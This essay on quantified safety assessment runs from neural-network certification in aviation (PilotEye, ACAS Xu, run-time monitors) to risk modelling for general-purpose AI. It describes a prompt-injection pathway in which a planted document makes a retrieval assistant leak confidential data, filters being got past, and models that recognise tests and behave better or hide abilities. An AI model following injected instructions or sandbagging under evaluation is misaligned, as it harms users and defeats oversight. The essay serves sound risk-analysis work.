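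A forward-facing camera takes 12-megapixel images, which ordinary software cuts into squares of 512 by 512 pixels. For every aircraft the network detects in a square, it outputs a box around the object, a category such as "rotorcraft" or "drone", and a confidence between 0 and 1. A tracking program, also ordinary software, links boxes from successive images into tracks. About once a second, the system reports each track's position, size and time to collision. The analysis covers daytime flight in good visibility, at least 300 feet above the ground.

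Daedalean fixes the network after training, so it cannot change in flight, and the same image always produces the same output. AOPA therefore describes the system as "always predictable", but this is true only of images the developers have already tried. Nobody can tell from the fixed numbers inside the network how it will respond to a new image of a glider in haze.

### Why a warning system can have a lower assurance level

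Cima and colleagues compare two uses of the same detector. In one it advises a pilot, and in the other it sends its output to an automatic flight control system with no pilot to correct it.

| Failure | Advises a pilot | Feeds automatic flight control |
|---|---|---|
| Stops working and reports the fault | Minor | Minor, or hazardous if another aircraft is on a collision course |
| Stops working silently, no collision threat | Major | Hazardous |
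| Stops working silently, collision threat | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
| Gives misleading traffic information without warning | Major, or hazardous if there is a collision threat | Catastrophic |

Most failures are less severe in the first column because the pilot is also looking out of the window. In the second column, a false detection near the ground could cause a crash by making the aircraft pitch down to avoid something that is not there.

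The advisory ratings are based on the assumption that pilots stay as alert to traffic after the system is installed. Boeing similarly assumed that pilots would respond promptly to MCAS. A detector that works well for hundreds of hours gives pilots a reason to look outside less, and its rare misses would then be more dangerous. Trials with ordinary pilots could measure that effect, which tests of the network alone would miss.

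Avidyne and Daedalean are seeking approval at DAL C, the development assurance level that normally goes with major failures. Two of the advisory failures in the table are hazardous, which on an airliner would usually call for level B. The FAA's guidance for small aeroplanes, AC 23.1309-1E, is more lenient. It divides these aeroplanes into four classes. Where a failure would be hazardous, it accepts level C for the main system in the lower three classes and for a secondary system in the highest. Level C is therefore plausible for PilotEye, but outsiders cannot check the argument because Daedalean has kept its fault tree and the levels it assigned confidential.

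The company's early roadmap also included an upgrade to level B for a system that would control the aircraft directly in an emergency landing. A wrong output could then reach the flight controls without going through a pilot.

### From an error rate to a failure condition

Under DO-178C, software gets an assurance level but no failure rate. Cima and colleagues go further and treat the neural network like an imperfect sensor, whose errors developers can measure. They estimate how often it misses aircraft and how often it reports aircraft that are not there, then use both distributions to analyze the tracker and the whole system.

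Suppose another aircraft comes onto a collision course once in 1,000 flight hours, and the complete system silently misses it in 1 case out of 200. These figures are invented:

10⁻³ × 0.005 = 5 × 10⁻⁶ per flight hour

This would meet the FAA's limit of 10⁻⁵ for a hazardous failure in the smallest class of aeroplane. In the highest class the limit is 10⁻⁷, and the system would exceed it by a factor of 50.

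The error rate in such a calculation must apply to images the network has not processed before. Machine-learning theory offers a limit, known as a generalisation bound, in this form:

E[m(f(x), f̂(x))] < E_in + ε

Here *x* is an image from the conditions in which the system will operate, *f(x)* is the correct answer and *f̂(x)* is the network's answer. The function *m* measures the difference between them, so the left side is the average error on new images. *E_in* is the average error developers measured on their own data, and ε is a margin that allows for their limited sample and shrinks as the dataset grows.

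### How loose the bounds are

The size of ε depends heavily on which data the developers use. If they test a finished network on *n* independent images that played no part in its training, a standard formula gives, at 95% confidence:

ε = √(3.0 / 2n)

With 10,000 test images, ε is about 0.012, so a network that was wrong on 1% of them would have a guaranteed error rate below about 2.2%. To reduce ε to 1 in 10,000, the developers would need about 150 million images. If the network made no mistakes, the formula for failure-free testing would give a better limit, and 30,000 images would be enough for an error-rate limit of 1 in 10,000.

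The guarantee weakens if developers try many networks on the same test images and keep the best one, because its score may be partly due to luck. With 100 candidates, the margin in the first example grows from 1.2 to 1.9 percentage points. Cima and colleagues warn that developers must carefully control any such comparison.

Bounds calculated from the training images are much looser, because training has already fitted the network to those images. One classical bound on the error rate is roughly √(d/n), where *d* measures how many different patterns a network of that design could fit and *n* is the number of training images. For a network with a million adjustable numbers and ten layers, *d* is on the order of 100 million. With a million training images, the bound is √100 = 10, or 1,000%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

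Researchers have since found tighter bounds of this kind. In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy guaranteed an error rate below about 16% for a small network that sorted handwritten digits into two groups. This was an advance in theory, but the bound was about five times the measured error rate of about 3%, which is a large gap for a safety assessment. For a product like PilotEye, a useful error estimate has to come from separate test data.

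### What the bounds assume

Both kinds of bound assume that developers have correctly identified the conditions in which the system will fly, and that test images and in-service images are independent samples from those conditions. Successive video frames are not independent, so developers cannot count each as a separate sample.

A bound on average error can also hide a dangerous weakness. If 1% of the images show an aircraft against dark ground below the horizon and the network misses them all, the average error rises by only one percentage point. Cima and colleagues recommend checking the average separately within parts of the operating range. This is sound advice, but if the range is divided into 50 parts, each part needs as many test images as the whole range did to get the same margin.

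A network's confidence scores can help only if they are calibrated. Among a large number of detections scored at 70% confidence, for example, about 30% should be wrong. Modern networks are often poorly calibrated. Developers can correct the scores after training with a simple formula fitted to separate data, but the correction applies only in conditions similar to those in that data.

### What the tracker can correct

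A 12-megapixel image contains about 50 of the squares that the network examines. At one image per second, the network examines 180,000 squares per hour, and a false detection in one of every 10,000 would give the pilot 18 false alarms an hour. The tracker avoids most of these by waiting for confirmation. If it required a second detection in the same place and the errors were independent, the rate would fall to about one false alarm in 550 hours.

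The tracker can also estimate an aircraft's position from its earlier movement when the network misses it in one image.

Neither technique helps much with errors that persist from frame to frame. Daedalean found that one network labelled a traffic cone as a helicopter. The network's training images included Robinson R66 helicopters, whose rotors rest on a part with a similar triangular shape. The cone looks much the same in the next frame, so a second detection repeats the mistake instead of exposing it.

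Cima and colleagues distinguish systematic errors from isolated ones, which changing a single pixel might correct. They advise developers to remove systematic errors through better training data where possible, and otherwise to find the conditions that produce them and handle those conditions differently. Common filtering methods assume that errors average out to zero and are uncorrelated over time, so developers need to test those assumptions on real sequences. The public version of the report omits the combined failure analysis of the network and tracker.

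### Recognising unfamiliar images

Since the error bound applies only to familiar conditions, the aircraft needs a way to detect unfamiliar ones, called an out-of-distribution monitor. The simplest kind compares altitude, location and time of day with the ranges in the requirements. Another measures each image's brightness, contrast and texture, preferably in separate regions, because glare in one corner can hide an aircraft even when the measurements for the whole image look normal.

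These measurements can miss a great deal, because no short list can capture everything that could be unusual about a square containing 786,432 numbers, three for each pixel. A more complex monitor uses a second neural network that compresses each image and tries to reconstruct it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unlike those in training, but a good one does not prove that the image is familiar, because the compression may have discarded whatever was unusual.

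A working monitor makes failures less severe. An unannounced failure of the detector would be major or hazardous, but it becomes minor if the monitor warns the pilot that the detector is unreliable in the current haze. However, a monitor that triggers too easily would leave the pilot without the detector on many hazy days.

The monitor's own misses have to go into the safety assessment. Suppose 1 image in 1,000 comes from unfamiliar conditions, such as wildfire smoke, and the monitor fails to flag a tenth of those. The bound offers no protection here, so a cautious analyst would assume that the network fails every time:

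0.001 × 0.1 × 1 = 10⁻⁴ per image

Further testing in ordinary weather would not reduce this figure. The share of unfamiliar images is also the hardest number to estimate, because it includes conditions that nobody has thought of. Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category is hard to estimate for the same reason.

### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA uses the term "learning assurance" for the evidence that developers properly collected data, trained a network and checked it. It extends development assurance to a component that nobody programmed line by line. EASA and Daedalean set out a process for it in their first report, in March 2020. EASA called the report "a first major step" in defining learning assurance.

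Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down one side and testing coming up the other. The new process has an extra dip for training, which makes it a W:

1. Write the system's requirements and decide which ones the network must meet.
2. Collect, label and check the data.
3. Choose the performance measures, the candidate designs and the training method.
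4. Train the candidates and select one.
5. Test the selected network on data reserved for that purpose.
6. Convert it to run on the aircraft's computer.
7. Test the converted network for accuracy, speed and memory use.
8. Check independently that the data matched the requirements and that the developers used them correctly.
9. Verify the requirements of the whole system.

The network has to be tested twice because step 6 can change its behaviour. Developers often round its internal numbers so that it runs faster on small hardware, and this can make a borderline detection disappear. An error bound from step 5 applies to the network as it was before conversion.

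Daedalean has to trace every item of training and test data from its source through labelling. It tests the finished system in hundreds of scenarios, using real and simulated video. The ordinary software around the network still has to follow DO-178C. Daedalean and the FAA also tried the W-shaped process on a landing-guidance network and described the work in a 2022 research report.

The process works best for a network that stays the same. Cima and colleagues leave open how to approve one that developers retrain after certification. An improved version could need much of the same evidence again, even if the developers changed only the training images.

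### Europe's proposed rules

In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules on AI in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. The proposals respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which the Union must take into account when it writes aviation rules. EASA calls the proposals "detailed specifications", which are technical standards without the direct force of a regulation. A manufacturer normally has to satisfy such standards once they are part of the agreed basis for certifying its product.

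*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA's proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist or cooperate with people. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation.

EASA has developed the technical content in a series of concept papers since 2021. Issue 2, from 2024, covers Level 1 systems, which assist a person, and Level 2 systems, which cooperate with one. PilotEye's advisory role puts it in Level 1. EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 3 in June and took comments until 12 August. The proposal adds Level 3, "advanced automation", in which the human may be remote or absent. It also covers two more techniques: reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, and symbolic AI,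 which works with explicit rules.

Reinforcement learning makes an error bound harder to calculate. PilotEye's network does not influence which image it receives next, but a network that steers the aircraft affects its own later inputs. If its behaviour changes, so do the conditions it encounters, and test data recorded with an earlier version may no longer represent them.

### The FAA's approach and the joint standard

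The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt in operation. PilotEye is a learned system. The distinction matters because test results apply only to the set of internal numbers that was tested. If those numbers changed during every flight, two aircraft with the same equipment could soon behave differently, and neither would match the version the regulator examined.

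The FAA wants to keep its existing safety rules wherever they are adequate. Engineers would still use the ordinary methods to decide how critical a system is and assign its assurance level. They would start with lower-risk uses and apply the lessons to more demanding ones. But the FAA acknowledges that conventional assurance depends on a designer being able to explain every aspect of the design, which isn't possible with a trained network.

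In June 2026 the FAA released *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a report on research done between 2021 and 2024. It recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI, and more research on real-time monitoring and on how people work with these systems. Paul, Prince and colleagues, mostly from GE, examined another approach for the FAA, based on "overarching properties". The developer argues that the system's intended behaviour is right, that the system carries it out, and that nothing else in the design causes unacceptable harm. This gives developers of networks more freedom than a fixed list of tasks would, but it requires more judgement from the regulator.

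Industry is supposed to write the detailed standard. In 2019, SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, formed a joint committee to write guidelines for machine learning in aircraft, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) shows that, as of August 2025, the committee had published a statement of concerns in 2021 and a taxonomy in 2024, but not the guidelines. Like DO-178C, the guidelines would be voluntary.

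The EASA and Daedalean reports come closest of these documents to giving a network a failure probability. They call for developers to estimate one and use it in the safety analysis, but they set no limit that every network must meet. EASA's concept papers also call for quantified limits on generalisation error but set no universal figure. EASA's summary of NPA 2025-07 mentions no failure probability. The FAA's roadmap relies on assurance levels, and the title of ARP6983 refers to "development and assurance guidelines".

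### Proving what a network will do

Engineers can sometimes avoid sampling by proving that a network never makes a particular mistake. The usual example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. It belongs to the ACAS X family, which the FAA's roadmap cites as an existing use of machine learning in aviation.

An early version of ACAS Xu used a table to choose among five instructions: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The table took up about 2 gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce it in less than 3 megabytes. Each network's five inputs are the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft.

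Each network contains 300 units that pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. For any given combination of units producing zero, the calculation is a set of linear equations, which a computer can check easily. But 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford published Reluplex, a program that avoids checking most of them.

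Reluplex proved, for example, that one network always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. It searched for any input within the stated range that would lead to different advice and established that none existed, which no number of successful tests could do.

Another property was false. If the two aircraft were far apart vertically and the last instruction was a weak left turn, the network was supposed to repeat that instruction or report that the conflict was over. Reluplex found a case where the network did neither. Reluplex ran out of time on a further property.

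Correct individual instructions do not guarantee that the aircraft miss each other. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* (2022), Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed whole encounters, in which each instruction changes the situation for the next one. Even assuming perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder flying straight, they found encounters that ended in a collision. The earlier proofs were correct but covered only single instructions, and nobody had proved the most important property, that the aircraft would not collide over a whole encounter.

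Proof is much harder to apply to PilotEye. An engineer can define "near and approaching from the left" with a few limits on distance and angle, but nobody can write down limits on 786,432 pixel values that include every image of a glider and exclude everything else. For image networks, researchers usually prove that small changes to the pixels of a particular image do not alter the network's answer. This rules out some erratic behaviour, but the answer may still be wrong.

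### A monitor that takes over

Run-time assurance adds simpler software to limit the consequences when the network fails. The ASTM standard F3269-17, written for drones, describes three trusted parts: a monitor that checks for unsafe conditions, a switch that disconnects the complex function (here the network), and a recovery function that returns the aircraft to safety. Cima and colleagues note that EASA does not recognise this standard as an acceptable means of compliance.

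In 2020, Darren Cofer and colleagues built a system that paired a neural network with a safety monitor for an aircraft taxiing along a runway centreline. The network found the line in camera images. The monitor could stop the aircraft if satellite and inertial navigation showed it too far to one side, or if a conventional vision program's result differed from the network's. A second neural network checked for unfamiliar images, but the designers did not trust it to enforce safety.

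The arithmetic is attractive. Suppose the network makes a dangerous steering error once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses 1 such error in 10,000:

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ per hour

Developers could support the network's share of this claim with about 3,000 hours of failure-free testing. The monitor's share would need 30,000 successful tests on realistic errors, which is feasible in simulation. As with any two channels, multiplying their failure probabilities is valid only if the conditions that cause errors in the network do not also cause errors in the monitor.

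Cima and colleagues have three main objections. A safe fallback may not exist, since stopping is reasonable on an empty taxiway but dangerous on an active runway. The monitor may need to be as capable as the network it checks. And even a perfect monitor only detects failures, so an aircraft whose network fails constantly would be safe but useless. They conclude that the network, its tracker and its out-of-distribution monitor should together have a high assurance level, and that adding a simpler safety system cannot lower the level required.

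Daedalean had a commercial interest in that conclusion, because its business depends on regulators accepting networks on evidence about the networks themselves. But the objection about the monitor is convincing for PilotEye. To catch a missed glider, a monitor would have to detect the glider too, and if simple software could do that reliably, nobody would need the network. AVSI, an aerospace research cooperative, has also asked when this architecture cannot work.

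Run-time assurance suits collision avoidance better because the original table is available as a fallback. In 2021, Mathieu Damour and colleagues proposed a hybrid ACAS Xu that uses the networks where engineers can verify them and parts of the table elsewhere. This saves less memory than replacing the whole table, but the aircraft never has to follow an unchecked instruction.

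## Applying these methods to general-purpose AI models

PilotEye has one task, so its developers could list what happens when it gets that task wrong. General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants, can write software, give medical advice or operate other programs by themselves. A single model may serve hundreds of millions of people, some of whom want help causing harm. Several research groups have nevertheless adapted fault trees, event trees and expert estimates to such models. To quantify a risk, they first have to choose a unit for it.

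### One in a billion per request

The FAA's figure of 10⁻⁹ applies to one flight hour, and a large fleet may fly 60 million hours in its whole life. An AI service with a billion requests a day handles 60 million of them in about an hour and a half. If it fails dangerously once in a billion requests:

10⁹ requests per day × 10⁻⁹ failures per request = 1 failure per day

To expect no more than one such failure in a century, the developer would need a failure rate below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ per request. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 10¹⁴ requests without such a failure, or 300 years of traffic, according to the formula for failure-free testing.

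*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the same harm can count as improbable or probable under that law, depending on whether the event is defined as "this conversation causes harm" or "some conversation this year causes harm". The estimate also depends on how the assessor treats uncertainty. If a model passes 10,000 test requests without a failure, its true failure rate could be anything from zero to about 3 in 10,000. At a billion requests a day, that is between zero and about 300,000 daily failures. A cautious assessor would use the upper figure, while a company hoping to avoid extra duties would prefer the lower one.

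Expected legal liability also grows with the number of queries. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) estimates a platform's yearly liability at about $10,000 by multiplying about 3 million queries a year by several small probabilities and a typical sum in damages. With a billion queries a day and everything else unchanged, the estimate would be more than $1 billion.

A developer can make the testing problem easier by measuring the failure rate only on dangerous requests. Suppose one request in a million asks for help with a serious crime. A service that handles a billion requests a day then gets 1,000 such requests, and one failure a day is a rate of 1 in 1,000. About 3,000 tests without a failure would support a claim that the rate is no higher than that, if the test requests resembled the real ones. But the public would still face one failure a day, so a rate per dangerous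 request is useful only alongside the number of those requests.

### Listing hazards by aspects of the system

Reactor analysts start with pumps, valves and pipes, whose failures they can count. A language model has no comparable parts. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, start from "aspects" of the system and its surroundings, which they sort into four categories:

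- **Capabilities** are what the system can do, such as planning or running other programs.
- **Domain knowledge** is expertise that could be dangerous, for example in biology or computer security.
- **Affordances** are what the system's surroundings allow, such as internet access.
- **Impact domains** are where harm would occur, from one person's privacy to an ecosystem.

The full list has about 60 aspects in ten groups. Assessors take one aspect at a time, imagine it at the highest level plausible for this system with everything else unchanged, and ask what new harm that would make possible. In a more thorough assessment, they also examine pairs of aspects. For instance, a model's knowledge of software flaws becomes more dangerous if the model also has privileged access to a company's network.

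Assessors have to consider the harm a model could do by performing a harmful task well, as well as the harm from its failures. A model might give a patient the wrong dose, but it might also design a very effective scam. Wisakanto and colleagues expect the larger harms to come from models that succeed at harmful tasks. An analyst who looks only for malfunctions would miss these hazards, and Leveson developed STPA to address the same problem.

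The method favours breadth over depth. Wisakanto and colleagues would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than a precise answer about a minor risk. They put the method into a spreadsheet, which was in early user testing when they published.

### One pathway through the assessment

Their example of a pathway from system to harm involves an AI assistant that looks up documents in a company's store before answering questions. It has six elements:

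1. **Source aspect:** the assistant can add outside documents to the store.
2. **First hazard:** an attacker supplies a document containing hidden instructions.
3. **Intermediate step:** the assistant processes the document and stores it.
4. **Propagation:** a routine question later brings up the document, and the assistant follows the instructions.
5. **Final hazard:** the assistant sends confidential data to the attacker.
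6. **Impact domain:** people lose privacy and security.

An assessor can trace these steps forward with an event tree or backward with a fault tree. A reactor analyst would then look up failure rates, but someone assessing an AI model has to combine whatever evidence exists, including test results, past incidents and judgement. For example, if testers got past a safety filter in 30% of their attempts, that is partial evidence about one step.

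Wisakanto and colleagues do not put numbers on this pathway. The following ones are invented and apply to one company over one year:

- An attacker supplies a poisoned document: 0.1
- The assistant stores it: 0.5
- The assistant later retrieves it and follows the instructions: 0.3
- The leak causes at least $10 million of damage: 0.02

0.1 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.02 = 3 × 10⁻⁴

Each probability assumes that the previous steps have happened. The assessor reports a band instead of the exact result, because the inputs are too uncertain to justify more. This result falls in likelihood level 5, which runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The severity scale has six levels:

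| Severity level | Deaths, at least | Damage, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1, marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million |
| 2, tragic | 20 | $200 million |
| 3, severe | 700 | $7 billion |
| 4, devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion |
| 5, extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion |
| 6, globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion |

Most of these rows equate one death with $10 million in damage. The damage figure for level 4 is a tenth of what that ratio implies and may be a misprint.

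A final table converts severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9. Severity 1 with likelihood 5 gives a risk level of 2. If 10,000 companies use the same assistant and attackers target them independently, about three breaches a year are likely among them, and the risk level rises to 4. It also rises to 4 if a single poisoned web page reaches 1,000 companies at once, because the damage would then total $10 billion. Engineers would call the second case a common-cause failure.

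The finished report card gives the highest risk level found in each group of aspects. This prevents an average from hiding a severe risk, but the report card does not add risks together, as a reactor study does with its accident sequences. If assessors found 100 separate pathways like this one, the total probability would be about 3%, which corresponds to a risk level of 4, but the report card would still show 2.

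The bands also have a gap. The lowest ordinary band ends at 1 in 100 million and the next begins at 1 in a trillion, so a yearly probability of 1 in a billion falls in neither. The FAA's figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour does fall within a band, because it adds up to about 9 × 10⁻⁶ over a year of continuous operation.

### Fixed requirements in five industries

Touzet and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, compared five older industries and concluded that each combines estimates of probability with fixed requirements that a system must meet however unlikely an accident is.

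| Industry | Fixed element | Use of probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The plant must withstand a list of severe accidents | PRA covering thousands of accident sequences |
| Aviation | An aircraft must still climb after an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off | Ratings of how likely and severe each hazard is |
| Finance | Banks must survive crisis scenarios set by regulators | Estimates of the loss a portfolio will exceed on, say, 5% of days |
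| Cybersecurity | Severity scores for known flaws, largely ignoring the chance of attack | Simulated yearly losses in money |
| US Navy submarines | Verified evidence that the hull stays watertight and the boat can recover from flooding | Selective use, for example for new lithium-ion batteries |

The evidence is weakest for cybersecurity, because nobody is required to act on a severity score. The submarine programme is the strictest and does not accept probabilistic assessments for certification, because nobody can verify them.

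Touzet and colleagues want the same combination for advanced AI. They argue that for some extremely severe harms "the probability of their occurrence must be zero". This is stricter than the precedents, since even the FAA's ban on catastrophic single failures leaves a small probability that two parts fail together. They also acknowledge that current AI models cannot meet such a fixed requirement. Nobody can list every possible accident for a system with so many uses, a model may get around a rule, and developers cannot directly test a catastrophe such as losing control of an AI system.

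### Proofs with a stated probability

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose a way to obtain stronger guarantees. It would require a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which proves that the AI meets the specification within the world model. The proof can be absolute or put an upper limit on the probability of harm.

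For an AI that controls an electricity grid, the proof might show that the probability of it causing a major blackout is below 1 in a million per year. The proof would cover every situation in the world model, including ones too rare to appear in tests. But it would not cover anything the world model leaves out, just as simulated tests do not cover anything the simulator leaves out. If there is a 1% chance that the model omits something, such as a coordinated attack, that makes the true probability 1 in 1,000 per year, that adds 1 in 100,000 per year to the overall risk, ten times the proven limit. The proofs about single ACAS Xu instructions had a similar weakness.

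The proposal suits tasks with a clear definition of harm, such as running a power grid. It is much harder to apply to a chatbot, because nobody has a mathematical definition of harmful advice. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help write the world models and the proofs. A computer can check the proofs regardless of who or what wrote them, but people still have to judge whether the world model is accurate.

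### Estimating damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks

In December 2025, SaferAI's researchers published numerical models of one kind of harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Analysts choose scenarios, break each into factors and estimate the damage without AI. They then choose indicators of AI ability, such as test scores, and ask experts how AI with those scores would change each factor. Finally, they combine the answers.

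For a cyberattack, the calculation has four factors. With invented figures for the case without AI:

200 attackers × 5 attempts each per year × 2% success × $1 million = $20 million per year

Suppose AI raises the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per successful attempt by 20% each, and the success rate from 2% to 3%. The expected damage rises to about $52 million, more than two and a half times its previous level, although no single factor has doubled.

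*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine types of attack. Its indicators are scores on Cybench and BountyBench, two sets of hacking tasks for AI. For one type of attack, nine cybersecurity experts estimated the factors, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again, which is a form of the Delphi method. To cover all nine types, the researchers also used language models to simulate experts, and one human expert checked the models' estimates for implausible values.

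Each expert gave a range as well as a best estimate. In a Monte Carlo simulation, random values were then drawn from the ranges many times and multiplied to give a spread of possible damage. In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time raised the expected damage. It rose significantly further for an AI that could reliably complete every task in both sets. None of the four factors accounted for most of the increase across the models.

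The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The simulated experts gave similar probabilities but often predicted smaller increases in the quantities, and they were more confident. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. The figures for "current" AI describe 2025 systems, so the higher estimates may now be more relevant.

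If each of the four factors could be three times too high or too low, and the errors are independent, their product could be about nine times too high or too low. It could be off by a factor of 81 if all four errors go in the same direction. Independence is doubtful here, because an AI that helps attackers write malicious software probably also helps them avoid detection.

Estimates for biological weapons are based on even less data. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that cybersecurity experts can consult decades of incident records, while biosecurity experts have to reason about attacks that have not happened. Broader surveys also depend on judgement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts how likely each level of harm was over five years in ten areas, from physical injury to privacy.

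### Objections and replies

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists the main difficulties, gathered at a workshop with 22 experts. Several of its authors had developed the methods described above, so most of these are weaknesses that supporters of risk modelling accept.

Probabilistic risk assessment depends on a list of accidents, and no list can cover everything a general-purpose model might do. Wisakanto and colleagues reply that a systematic search at least finds more dangers than the usual practice of testing for a few familiar ones. Jackson and colleagues accept that an incomplete set of scenarios may give only a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound can justify stopping a release if it already exceeds the limit, but it cannot show that a release is safe, because the missing scenarios could add enough risk to exceed the limit.

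Unlike mechanical failures, attacks can change in response to a safeguard. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts a year, half by a method that works 10% of the time and half by one that works 5% of the time. They succeed 7.5 times a year on average. A new safeguard then cuts the first method's success rate to 1%. An analysis that assumes attackers won't switch methods gives an average of 3 successes a year, but if they all switch to the second method, the average will be 5. Attackers can also repeat their attempts. If a filter has a 99.9% chance of stopping each attempt, independently of the others, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

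Modellers can include such reactions, but each one adds more numbers to estimate. They can also update a simple model often, although participants doubted that the field has enough people and money to keep up. The fixed model in this example correctly predicts that the safeguard reduces successful attacks, but it overstates the benefit.

**Models that recognise a test.** A pump behaves the same way whether or not an engineer is measuring it, but an AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual, or deliberately do badly to hide an ability. More tests of the same kind would not solve either problem. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, 3,000 clean results are weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

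I think this is the most serious of the four objections, because it undermines the measurements. More realistic tests, inspection of the model's internal workings and monitoring of real use can reduce the problem. Monitoring soon reveals failures that happen every day, but it would detect a one-time catastrophe too late to prevent it. The developer could instead assume that the software fails and show that other safeguards would limit the harm, as the NRC asks of reactor owners. This works only if those safeguards do not depend on the same model behaving well.

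A figure such as "$52 million a year" can look firmer than it is when nine people guessed its inputs. Supporters of quantified estimates reply that a written number lets critics find exactly where they disagree, whereas two people can agree that a risk is "significant" and mean very different things. Jackson and colleagues add that risk models with different totals can still rank the same safeguard as most helpful. They suggest running several models side by side, as climate scientists do.

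These replies are reasonable for comparing safeguards, but they give less support to a claim that a risk is below a fixed limit. Checking such a claim would require data on outcomes, and these catastrophes have not occurred. Researchers can still test parts of a risk model, for example by giving some novice hackers access to an AI and comparing their measured improvement with the experts' prediction.

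*Scalable Delphi* (2026) examines replacing scarce experts with language models, and cites earlier work that found only a moderate correlation between simulated and human ratings. Jackson and colleagues warn that it is circular to estimate the danger of AI models by asking AI models, particularly if more capable ones might have reasons to understate it.

### Proposals for numerical limits

Most AI companies currently set capability thresholds, promising stronger safeguards if a model can do something dangerous, such as give "meaningful uplift" to a person making a biological weapon. These thresholds don't include an estimate of how likely or severe the harm may be, so they can't show whether the safeguards are sufficient.

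A risk threshold would limit the harm itself. Murray and colleagues suggest expressing risk in the form "an X% probability of more than $Y in annual cyber damage", which a regulator could compare with a fixed limit. They cite the FAA's one-in-a-billion figure as a model and describe it as mandatory, although it appears only in guidance.

In January 2026, Jackson and others proposed calculating the probability with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each factor's probability depends on the factors that influence it. Crossing a limit would trigger an audit or a pause in deployment. Unlike simple multiplication, the method can account for dependence between factors, but it needs many estimates. A factor with ten yes-or-no influences requires 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination.

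Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung made a more cautious proposal in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), which is that companies use risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. This suits the present evidence better, because a company can measure a capability much more reliably than it can estimate a yearly probability of disaster.

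Any limit would also have to account for the number of models. Suppose a government wants the yearly probability of an AI-assisted attack that kills 1,000 people to stay below 1 in 1,000. If it applied that limit to each of 50 models, the total probability could reach about 5%. Dividing the limit equally, as the British authority did with catastrophic failure conditions, would give each model a limit of 1 in 50,000. An estimate that could be wrong by a factor of nine in either direction would often not show whether a model complied.

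### What the law requires and what developers publish

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes a voluntary way to comply. Signatories agree to analyse at least four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

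Measure 3.3 of the Code calls for risk modelling with "state of the art" methods. As Jackson and colleagues note, it does not define the term, and experts have not agreed on a definition. Signatories must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they can give the estimate in words, such as "moderate", so a company could follow the Code without calculating any probability.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. It sets no numerical threshold for how likely such an incident must be.

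| Document | Legal force | Limit on the probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Binding law | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with the Act | None, companies set their own criteria |
| California's SB 53 | Binding law | None |
| Developers' own frameworks | Company policy, which SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow | Generally none |

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also begun to use safety cases. In one common type, the developer argues from inability, for example that a model that fails a set of hacking tasks could not give much help with a real attack. Once a model passes the tasks, the developer can no longer use that argument and has to show that its safeguards are effective.

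Touzet and colleagues warn that a safety case is no substitute for a risk model. People writing a safety case look for enough evidence to support the claim that a system is safe, which can lead them to overlook ways it could cause harm. A long argument can also be weaker than it looks. If it depends on 20 independent claims, each 99% certain, the chance that all of them are true is only about 82%.

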